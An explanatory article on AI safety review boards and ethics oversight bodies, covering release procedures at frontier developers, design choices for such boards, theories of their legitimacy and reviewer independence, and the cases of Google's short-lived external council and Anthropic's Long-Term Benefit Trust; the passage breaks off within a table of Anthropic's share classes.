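# Legitimacy and Failure of AI Safety Review Boards and Ethics Oversight Bodies

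## What AI review bodies are and where they sit

An AI review body is a board, committee, council or outside team that judges whether an AI system or project is safe or ethical to build, release or use. Companies set up most of these bodies, and governments set up a few. Some are groups of employees who meet before a launch. Others are committees of directors, legally separate trusts, or small research organisations that test a model by agreement with its developer. Most can only advise, but a few can stop a release.

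AI review bodies matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The company that builds such a model holds nearly all the evidence about its dangers, including the unreleased model, the test results and the logs of its behavior in training. Outsiders therefore have to rely on somebody who has seen that evidence and will report on it honestly. A common complaint is that the company under review often chooses the reviewers, pays them and controls what they see.

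### Review bodies and their neighbours

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition includes committees with a very general brief. A review body has the narrower job of judging systems or projects submitted to it.

A board of directors has a broader job than a review body. It sets the company's strategy, oversees its risks, can replace its senior executives, and answers for commercial results as well as safety. It can also form a review body from its own members. A regulator gets its power from statute and can act whether or not the company agrees. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 under an export-control directive, days after the model's release, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in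 which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute regularly grades AI companies. A company's review body, by contrast, usually has only the powers that a charter, a contract or the company's own policy gives it.

Safety research teams produce the evidence that reviewers judge. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety. Either way, the team was separate from the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews such work before a release.

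A technical evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tasks. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new Californian and European rules, test results are one input among several. Some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but crossing a test's threshold does not prove that the model has reached that level. Someone still has to weigh the scores alongside expert opinion and the quality of the tests, and decide how much risk is acceptable.

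All these bodies resemble an older one, the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The law requires this approval for much of that research. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could act as an IRB with a broader remit, covering safety and ethics generally.

People usually classify review bodies as internal or external. Internal reviewers are people the company employs or directs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is internal, and so is AETHER, a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leaders on AI. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, is external. Google and Axon, a maker of police equipment, also set up external advisory panels. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it in 2019, and nine of the eleven members of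 Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022.

Outside assessors, another external type, examine a particular model and need not sit as a standing board. Some work for governments. For example, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, evaluate frontier models. A committee of directors is harder to classify as internal or external, because its members are not ordinary employees but share responsibility for the organisation whose work they review.

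### One release, step by step

OpenAI has a written release procedure, and the case of its model Astra shows parts of it in use. The procedure is part of the company's safety framework, the general term for a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level of capability calls for extra safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and described it as still the foundation when it issued a newer governance framework in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). This account follows the April 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would update that text, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, so details may have changed.

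Staff first run automated tests and sometimes add slower "deep dive" evaluations, which may draw on human experts. They compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. On 7 August, after several days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI found that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every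 stage.

Staff then write up their findings in a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections around it and how well they work. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a more demanding document called a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats the safety case as something to build towards. It also proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Reviewers could then get involved well before there is a product to release.

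At present the main point of entry for internal reviewers is after the reports. The Safety Advisory Group receives both of them, together with an estimate of the risk that other companies' models already pose, and it may ask independent experts for an opinion. Under the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, the group can then return one of three answers:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and recommends deployment.
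- It wants further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends stronger ones or different conditions of release.

The group sends its answer, with reasons, to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The framework also explicitly allows leadership to decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

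Directors oversee this decision. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it, and the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. According to OpenAI's announcement making the committee independent, company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can hold back a release. It therefore learns about a release late and mostly from management, although it may ask for more information.

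Outside assessment can feed into the internal review or run beside it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it as evaluation that confirms, or adds evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) received access to the final version and a "railfree" version. It also received the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer), a technical setup guide, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR produced a public evaluation, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve. Some assessors now work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

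OpenAI's written process ends with publication. For major deployments, the company commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each risk category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Much of this appears in a system card, a document released with the model. The company also commits to considering every six months whether to update the formal risk report on its most capable models, and a serious incident can reopen the assessment sooner. A review body could usefully be involved again at that stage, when there is evidence from real use.

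Other developers divide the work differently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve the risk report, then share the report and their decision with the board and an outside trust. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides after specialists review the remaining risk. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not establish which of DeepMind's internal bodies, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives.

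### Five design questions

A company that wants a review body has to decide what kind. In 2023, before the current safety frameworks existed, Schuett and colleagues organised that choice around five questions.

Their first question is what the board should be responsible for. It might advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. A board can have several of these responsibilities, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has at least two. But more responsibilities are not always better. If other teams come to rely on the board's risk assessments, they may do their own less thoroughly, which is dangerous when the board has time only for a quick check.

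Legal structure involves the sharpest trade-offs. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract, which gives it more independence and a way to enforce its decisions. But it may wait longer for information and understand the company less well. Internal reviewers know whom to ask for information, but management can disband them, and they have less protection if they recommend something unwelcome.

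Membership covers appointment, removal, size, expertise, time commitment and pay. The boards that Schuett and colleagues counted ranged from 8 members on Google's short-lived council to 22 on Meta's Oversight Board. The time members commit may matter more than how many there are. Axon's ethics board had two official meetings a year, with contact as needed in between. That schedule would hardly suit a committee that has to assess a frontier model before launch.

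Voting rules determine how many members must support a board's decision. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes. If the rules require only a majority of those present and seven attend, four votes are enough, so a minority of the board can decide. Schuett and colleagues thought it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions binding on the company. Even an external board with a contract cannot physically force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach.

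The remaining item is resources, meaning money, information and access to outside expertise. Information is probably the hardest to arrange. A company can withhold material, send it late or bury the important part in a long document, any of which can harm the review even if unintended. The paper's remedy is to use several sources and check them against one another.

Parts of the framework are out of date. The 2023 paper identified only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and mentioned the right to appoint some of a company's directors only as a possible extension. Anthropic's trust now has that right. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is also hard to classify as internal or external, because it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business. The paper acknowledges that it leaves open who should oversee a powerful ethics board.

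### The main bodies in late 2026

The entries below for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's model reviewers are based on the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to 3 June 2026. Those for Microsoft and Meta's Oversight Board are based on Schuett and colleagues and describe those bodies as they were in 2023.

| Body | Inside or outside | Who appoints | Can it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
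| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Inside | OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | No. Leadership decides |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Part of the nonprofit that controls the company | Members come from the nonprofit's board | Yes. It can halt a release |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Mostly indirectly, by choosing directors; some risk reports need its approval |
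| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council | Inside | Unclear | They can approve response plans; power to halt a release is unclear |
| Microsoft: AETHER Committee (2023) | Inside | Unclear | No. It advises leadership |
| Meta: specialist reviewers of AI models | Inside | Unclear | No. A senior executive decides |
| Meta: Oversight Board (2023) | Outside, with Meta's money passing through a trust | Trustees, whom Meta appoints | Yes, but on Facebook and Instagram content |
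| METR and similar assessors | Outside | The developer invites them | No |

The "yes" for the Safety and Security Committee reflects the authority that Fortune (2025) reported when the committee had four members. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to the committee, which is chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company would also establish a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. In autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and a Mission Advisory Council, as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety at the company.

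The Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in xAI's risk management framework, and found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

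## What makes a review body legitimate

Most AI review bodies cannot enforce their judgements, so their effect depends on whether other people accept them. Few of those people can check a judgement themselves, because the developer holds the evidence. For example, a hospital manager who hears that a board has cleared a new model has to decide how far to rely on the board without seeing any test results. Roughly, the board is legitimate if she has good reason to rely on it.

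### Deserving acceptance and getting it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which issue rules and penalize violations. A board that only advises does not rule, so it makes the weaker claim that its judgements deserve acceptance or support.

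One part of their account applies directly to AI boards. A legitimate institution gives people a "content-independent" reason to comply, one that holds whether or not they like the particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason even for a rule she finds silly. Similarly, a legitimate AI board gives people a reason to take its verdict on a model seriously even if they have never examined the model themselves.

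People can believe that a review board is legitimate even if it does not deserve their support. Sociologists have studied this belief at length, and *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) reviews their research and describes three main forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. For example, a software firm might support an AI board because the board's approval helps the firm sell its products. Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's approval, so a researcher might support the same board because she thinks independent review is right. Cognitive legitimacy rests on the institution's being easy to understand or taken for granted. If AI reviews became routine, most people might expect one before every release without giving it further thought, as they expect a company's accounts to be audited.

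A board can have much more of one kind of legitimacy than the other, as two invented examples show. Company A appoints five famous professors to its board, introduces them at a press conference, then sends them a two-page summary of each model the day before launch. Newspapers quote the board's approvals and customers find them reassuring, so the board has plenty of sociological legitimacy but hardly any normative legitimacy. Company B's board has full access to each model, publishes its reasons and has twice persuaded the company to delay a release. But nobody has heard of its members, and an earlier scandal damaged the company's reputation, so outsiders assume the board is a front and give it less support than it deserves.

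Google's external council lasted only a week, so it had no time to earn support through its work. Schuett and colleagues recount that it met strong resistance over some of its members. People who object to a board's membership are usually making the normative claim that the board does not deserve acceptance, whatever others believe. Buchanan and Keohane make the same observation about disputes over the World Trade Organization.

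### Participation, process and results

Political scientists have mostly studied what makes governments legitimate. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) takes two ideas from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy, which corresponds to government by the people, means that binding decisions should come from the real preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy, which corresponds to government for the people, means that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve on their own. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2013) adds throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process between preferences and results, which covers efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

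For an AI review body, input legitimacy would require that people who bear the risk have some say in who sits on the board, or in how much risk it may accept. Throughput legitimacy would require competent reviewers, a known procedure, written reasons, and a hearing for people outside the company. Output legitimacy would require that the board make releases safer than they would otherwise have been. A smooth process does not guarantee this, because a board can hold prompt, well-run meetings and still clear a dangerous model.

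The three kinds of legitimacy differ in how well they can substitute for one another. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that good results may make up for weak participation, and wide participation for poor results, but even an excellent process cannot make up for a failure in either. A bad process damages both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's real achievements, such as its work on enlarging the European Union. An AI board with a good record could lose its standing in the same way if a member turned out to hold shares in the company it oversees. Scharpf (2003) is stricter, and holds in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that strength in one kind of legitimacy never fully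 makes up for a lack of another.

This framework fits a company's board awkwardly. Scharpf thinks majority rule presupposes people who see themselves as a "we", and the people exposed to a frontier model live in many countries and share no electorate. Input legitimacy is therefore the hardest of the three for any AI board to achieve. Scharpf also argues that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake, so policies that affect life, liberty or property need stronger arguments than uncontroversial policies do. By that reasoning, a board that reviews whether a chatbot is polite needs much less justification than a board that decides whether a model would help people attack hospitals.

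### Integrity and the right kind of accountability

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a standard of legitimacy for global institutions, which no world electorate could authorise. They presume that such an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, and they add three substantive criteria. It must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more. It must also have institutional integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches the procedures and goals it announces. An institution's claim gets stronger as it meets more of these criteria, and meets them more fully, but they are not strictly necessary conditions.

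An institution lacks integrity when its actions repeatedly and grossly depart from what it professes. Buchanan and Keohane's main case is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food while under sanctions. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil through the program, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. The most damaging charge was that UN bodies had not followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

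An outsider can apply this test to an AI company without making technical judgements about its models. Suppose a charter promises the board two weeks with every major model, but in one year the board saw only four of ten before launch. Comparing the charter with the dates would show that the company had broken its promise. In a real case, Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, according to Schuett and colleagues. This single episode does not establish a pattern, but it led to the 2022 resignations from the board.

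Buchanan and Keohane are wary of the common demand for more accountability because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. They define accountability as having a standard, information about whether somebody is meeting it, and the ability to penalize those who fall short. The World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but that accountability did little for the people living under its policies. An internal AI committee could likewise be fully accountable to the chief executive. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require that outsiders be able to contest the terms of accountability, including who should hold the institution to account.

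Judging whether a board is legitimate requires information that insiders are often reluctant to give. Buchanan and Keohane suggest treating that reluctance as evidence. It may be very hard to find out whether an institution is breaking its own rules, but it is much easier to find out that it refuses to answer questions about them. If the seller of a used car won't let a buyer bring a mechanic, the buyer can reasonably suspect the car. Similarly, if a company persistently will not disclose what its board reviewed and concluded, outsiders may presume that the board is illegitimate.

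This standard for treaty organisations needs some adjustment before it can apply to a committee inside a business, where the consent of democratic states has no close counterpart. But Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public, and the criteria of benefit and integrity do not require the institution to be public.

### Fair process where people disagree

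Health care has produced a more procedural account. The philosopher Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied how American health insurers decide which treatments to cover. In *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, Daniels explains why such decisions need a fair process. In 1990 an Oregon commission ranked treatments by cost and benefit, and it placed tooth capping above appendectomy. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, many times the price of capping a tooth, so the small benefits of many capped teeth added up to more than one saved life. Most people find that ranking absurd, but they disagree about when many small benefits should outweigh one large one, and Daniels does not expect them to agree on a principle soon.

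AI reviewers face the same difficulty when they weigh modest conveniences for millions of users against a small chance of grave harm to a few. Daniels and Sabin's answer, accountability for reasonableness, assumes that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* (2015) summarises it. The process has four conditions. The health-care column below follows *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, and the last column applies each condition to AI.

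| Condition | In health care | For an AI review body |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Decisions rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant | Reasons concern the likely harms and benefits and who bears them. A wish to meet the quarter's sales target would not count |
| Publicity | The public can see decisions and the reasons for them | The board publishes its verdicts and reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker |
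| Appeal | People can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it | Staff, researchers and affected groups can ask the board to look again, for example after an incident |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation keeps the other conditions in force | A charter, contract or law stops the company from dropping the process when it becomes inconvenient |

"Fair-minded" here describes people who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another. An executive does not meet this description when she accepts an argument she would reject if her own family bore the risk.

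A fair process can still produce an unfair result. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that Daniels's account gives cost-effectiveness calculations too large a role and so treats some individuals unfairly for the sake of groups. An AI board could follow all four conditions and still approve a release that helps millions while leaving a few people at serious risk. Buchanan and Keohane's first criterion, which bars persistent serious injustice, would partly remedy this because it applies however good the procedure is.

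### The argument from the company's consent

A company may have a simpler defence of its board:

1. The company created the board.
2. The company accepts the board's judgement.
3. Therefore the board is legitimate.

The company usually creates the board and gives it a charter, a budget and a place in the company's procedures. But a company can only hand over authority that it already has. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point against the view that state consent is enough to make an international institution legitimate. Many states abuse their own citizens, and a state without legitimacy cannot give any to an institution. An AI company is in a better position than a tyranny because it has real authority over its products and staff, but it has no authority to accept risks on behalf of strangers.

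A company's acceptance of its board's judgement is meaningful only if the company commits to following the verdict before knowing what it is. Without that commitment, acceptance is hard to establish. Suppose a board gives ten verdicts in a year, eight in favour of release and two against, and the company follows the eight and overrides the two. It can truthfully report that it followed its board 80% of the time, even though it would have made the same decisions without a board.

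Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the company's acceptance give everybody else a reason to accept the board. Scharpf traces the force of consent to a maxim of Roman law, *volenti non fit iniuria*, which holds that a person who has consented cannot claim damages. The maxim applies well to the company, which cannot complain if a board it agreed to obey delays a profitable launch. It applies less well to customers who clicked on the terms of service, particularly if their employer left them little choice, and not at all to people who never dealt with the company. A model like OpenAI's Astra could break into a hospital's systems even if the hospital had never heard of the company's reviewers.

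Scharpf describes the same mismatch between countries. The German central bank had full democratic legitimacy at home to set interest rates, but its decisions could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. The argument from consent therefore faces a strong objection, which is that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it.

Defenders of private boards can reply that this objection would rule out every private body, because none can represent everyone. Buchanan and Keohane reject the demand for global democracy on similar grounds, since there is no worldwide political structure through which people could exercise control and no worldwide public that deliberates together. If universal consent were necessary, every available institution would fail, including national regulators, whose decisions also affect foreigners. Insisting on it would leave the release decision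 to the company's executives alone, who represent the public even less. Buchanan and Keohane therefore compare an institution with the feasible alternatives, rather than requiring everyone affected to take part.

The reply succeeds against the demand for universal consent, but how far it supports a particular board depends on what that board is compared with. Almost any board looks good compared with no review at all. A more informative comparison is with a better board that the company could reasonably have set up, perhaps one with more time or the right to publish. Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of comparative benefit uses this kind of comparison, and they add that an institution that persistently declines to improve when it could gives evidence of incompetence or lack of commitment. The company also still has obligations to people outside it. Because they did not consent, they have a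 stronger claim to public reasons and to some way of challenging the result.

The argument from consent shows only that the company's agreement binds the company. By breaking that agreement, the company can wrong the board and those who relied on the board.

### A secret board and an ignored board

A board could keep its members, methods and verdicts secret and still be excellent when judged by its output. For example, it might review 100 models, 10 of which are too dangerous to release. If it stopped nine of those 10 and wrongly stopped one of the 90 safe ones, it would be right 98 times out of 100.

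Outsiders have no way of knowing this. If a dangerous release causes visible harm only one time in ten, a board that approves all ten dangerous models has a 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, chance of a clean record, meaning one with no visible harm. The excellent board approves only one of the ten, so its chance is 90%. A clean record after 100 reviews is therefore about 2.6 times as likely with the excellent board as with the one that approves everything. That gives outsiders some evidence that the board is good, but it is weak support for trusting it with other people's lives, and 100 reviews would take most developers years.

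The company's executives have good reason to follow this board because they can see its verdicts and the test results, but the hospital manager, who cannot see them, does not. Nobody in her position can rely on a thought experiment's assumption that the board is nearly always right. Even if she could, the board would still be deciding in private how much danger other people should live with, and a good record of predicting harm does not show how much danger is acceptable.

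Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a working method of attack would cause the harm the review is meant to prevent. Buchanan and Keohane also accept that negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture. They favour a very strong presumption of openness that good reasons can rebut. A board might keep dangerous details confidential and still publish its procedure, members and general reasons.

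In the opposite hypothetical case, the board draws its members from many countries and walks of life, takes expert advice, meets in public and explains every verdict. It is exactly as accurate as the secret board, but the company ignores its verdicts and releases all ten dangerous models. By Schmidt's account, the good process cannot compensate for the lack of results, and by Buchanan and Keohane's, the board provides little of the benefit that justified creating it.

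The company is at fault for ignoring the board's judgements, which still deserve acceptance. The arrangement as a whole lacks legitimacy, because the company claims credit for being reviewed while the review changes nothing. This is one form of ethics washing, the use of ethical review for show. The board's public warnings may still do some good elsewhere, if a regulator, an insurer or the company's own staff act on them. A board whose warnings were private and ignored would not have that effect.

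A review body can also take part in the work without having authority over it, which is a less extreme version of the ignored board. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Across the twelve projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, funding and model access behind it had partial independence at most. These were test teams rather than review boards, but the same lesson applies.

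### Risk reduction as the only test

One view is that only risk reduction matters. Schuett and colleagues assess the design of ethics boards by how far each choice would reduce risk, defined as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They do not claim that nothing else counts, but their method could easily lead to that conclusion. The view has considerable merit. A board's careful record-keeping does little for patients whose hospital a cyberattack has shut down. Buchanan and Keohane themselves hold that the case for global institutions rests primarily on what those institutions deliver. Openness and inclusiveness can also make an institution less efficient, as Schmidt notes, and a slow board might give its advice too late to help.

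As a complete theory, however, the view has two problems. The first is that results are hard to measure. Nobody observes the disasters that a board prevented, and the calculation for the secret board shows how little a clean record proves. People outside the company have to judge a board largely by what they can see, such as who appoints it, what it has access to and whether the company responds to it. On this reasoning, a good process matters partly as evidence of good results.

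The other problem is that people who agree on every number may still disagree about what to do. Suppose one release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and another will almost certainly kill ten. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases, but many people would judge the two releases differently and would want to know who would die and who would profit. Schuett and colleagues say that defining an acceptable level of risk is extremely difficult, and that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most. The goal of reducing risk does not specify which risks a board should trade against which benefits. Somebody has to decide that, and the people who bear the consequences can reasonably ask who decided and why.

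Risk reduction should probably carry the most weight all the same. A board that never makes any release safer, directly or through the people who read its warnings, has failed however fair its procedures. In an emergency, a rough board may deserve support for a time if the alternative is grim and the board has the means and the will to correct its faults. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions of this kind. Outside emergencies, a review body's claim to legitimacy grows with how fully it meets these conditions:

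- **Independence.** Reviewers can reach and state an unwelcome judgement without risking their position or their income.
- **Influence.** Their judgement can change the decision, and a company that overrides it has to give reasons.
- **Information.** Reviewers see enough evidence to judge, and outsiders learn enough to judge the reviewers.
- **Good faith.** Everyone involved is candid and open to an outcome that they did not want.
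- **Integrity.** What the body and the company do matches what they announced, over years and not only at the launch.
- **Contestability.** People can challenge a judgement from outside, and reviewers who disagree can say so, or leave.

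## Who appoints, removes and pays the reviewers

Reviewers are independent when they can reach and state a judgement without having a stake in the answer or fearing the party they review. An engineer who owns shares in the company may read ambiguous test results too hopefully and misjudge them. A colleague may judge them correctly but keep quiet because his manager wants to ship the model.

Independence differs from neutrality, which means having no prior view. A professor who has argued for years that AI companies move too fast is not neutral, but she is independent if she has tenure and takes no money from the company under review. Expertise is also distinct from independence and can conflict with it, because the people who know most about frontier models often work for a developer, used to, or hope to. An outside reviewer is not always more independent than an employee. A consultant who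 earns 60% of her income from one developer has a large stake in keeping its business, while an employee whose contract protects him from dismissal over his verdicts may have much less to fear.

A company can truthfully announce a panel of distinguished outside experts who are not independent. Their independence depends mostly on who appoints them, who can remove them and who pays them.

### How judgement bends without corruption

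The way a board is appointed can bias its decisions even if every member votes honestly and no executive asks for a favour. If 30 in every 100 qualified people would object to a certain borderline release, a board of five drawn at random has about a 17% chance of containing no objector. If the company instead invites only people its executives have enjoyed working with, and 10 in 100 of those would object, the chance rises to about 59%.

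The power to remove reviewers influences them mostly because they anticipate its use. A reviewer on a renewable one-year term may want to stay because she believes she does some good there, so she saves her objections for the cases that matter most. Each release then seems not quite serious enough to risk losing her seat over, and she holds back without the company ever having to threaten her.

Researchers have studied the effect of pay most closely in accounting, where companies choose and pay the auditors who check their books. After the scandals at Enron and other American companies, Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Moore and colleagues think unconscious bias is much more common than deliberate corruption, the usual explanation, in which an auditor weighs the fee against her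 honesty and decides to lie. The auditor wants to be accurate, but she looks harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence and settles doubtful items in the client's favour. Each concession is small and makes the next one seem normal. Threats of punishment do little to stop this, because she does not think she is doing anything wrong.

Several experiments support the psychology behind the theory. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer had pairs of people negotiate a settlement over a motorcycle accident, with one person representing the injured rider and the other the driver. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who read it first. The bias apparently arose during the reading, as people noticed the facts that helped their side.

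Even professionals can be biased toward whoever hires them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a test in which 139 working auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company under audit had hired them, while others imagined working for a different firm that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports that people kept their slanted estimates even in private and when rewarded for accuracy, which suggests that they believed them.

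These are short exercises with imaginary clients, whereas real auditors risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied actual audits and found no significant link between the fees a client paid its auditor for other services and the auditor's willingness to warn that the client might fail. The size of the bias in practice is therefore uncertain. But AI reviewers have weaker safeguards against this bias than auditors do. Few of them face lawsuits from people who relied on their verdicts, and the evidence that would expose a bad verdict usually stays with the developer.

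Bazerman and colleagues proposed that an auditor should have a fixed contract that the client cannot end early or renew, with a fee set in advance, and should not take a job with the client afterwards. Few AI review bodies come close to meeting these conditions.

### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of technologies such as facial recognition. They included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Many of Google's staff objected to her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment, and nearly 2,500 signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher and another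 appointee, declined to serve. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

MIT Technology Review asked about a dozen specialists what had gone wrong, and they disagreed. Some blamed the membership. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, thought Google had favoured "viewpoint diversity" over the people most likely to suffer from its products. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that the council had only one philosopher, comparing it to a law council with one lawyer. Others blamed the selection process. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program, said Google had published no criteria for choosing members, and Ellen Pao, a campaigner for diversity in technology, criticised it for not telling the whole group who they would be working with. Others focused on power. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted a body that could reject projects, and the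 writer Adam Greenfield doubted that any advisory panel would stand in the way of what the market demanded.

The dispute over James explains the timing of the council's collapse, but the way Google selected members seems a better explanation of the collapse itself. Replacing James would not have solved the problem, because Google would still have had no public rule for choosing her successor, and her supporters could have said that staff petitions now decided who sat on the council. If Google had published criteria, it might have noticed beforehand that she did not meet them, or had an argument for keeping her.

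The council's lack of power cannot directly explain its collapse, since nobody had yet tried to use the powers it had. That weakness would have mattered later if the members had objected to a profitable product. It may also explain why Google lost so little by closing the council, since no launch depended on it. The petitioners had asked Google to remove only one member, but it dissolved the whole council. A charter and fixed terms would at least have made that harder.

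### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to keep its executives from controlling most appointments to its board of directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, chooses a majority of the directors. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

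Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock with very different rights. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how those rights divide the seven board seats.

| Holder | Class | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with a further approval needed for one seat |
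| A company owned by the seven co-founders | F (one share) | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Certain limited matters |
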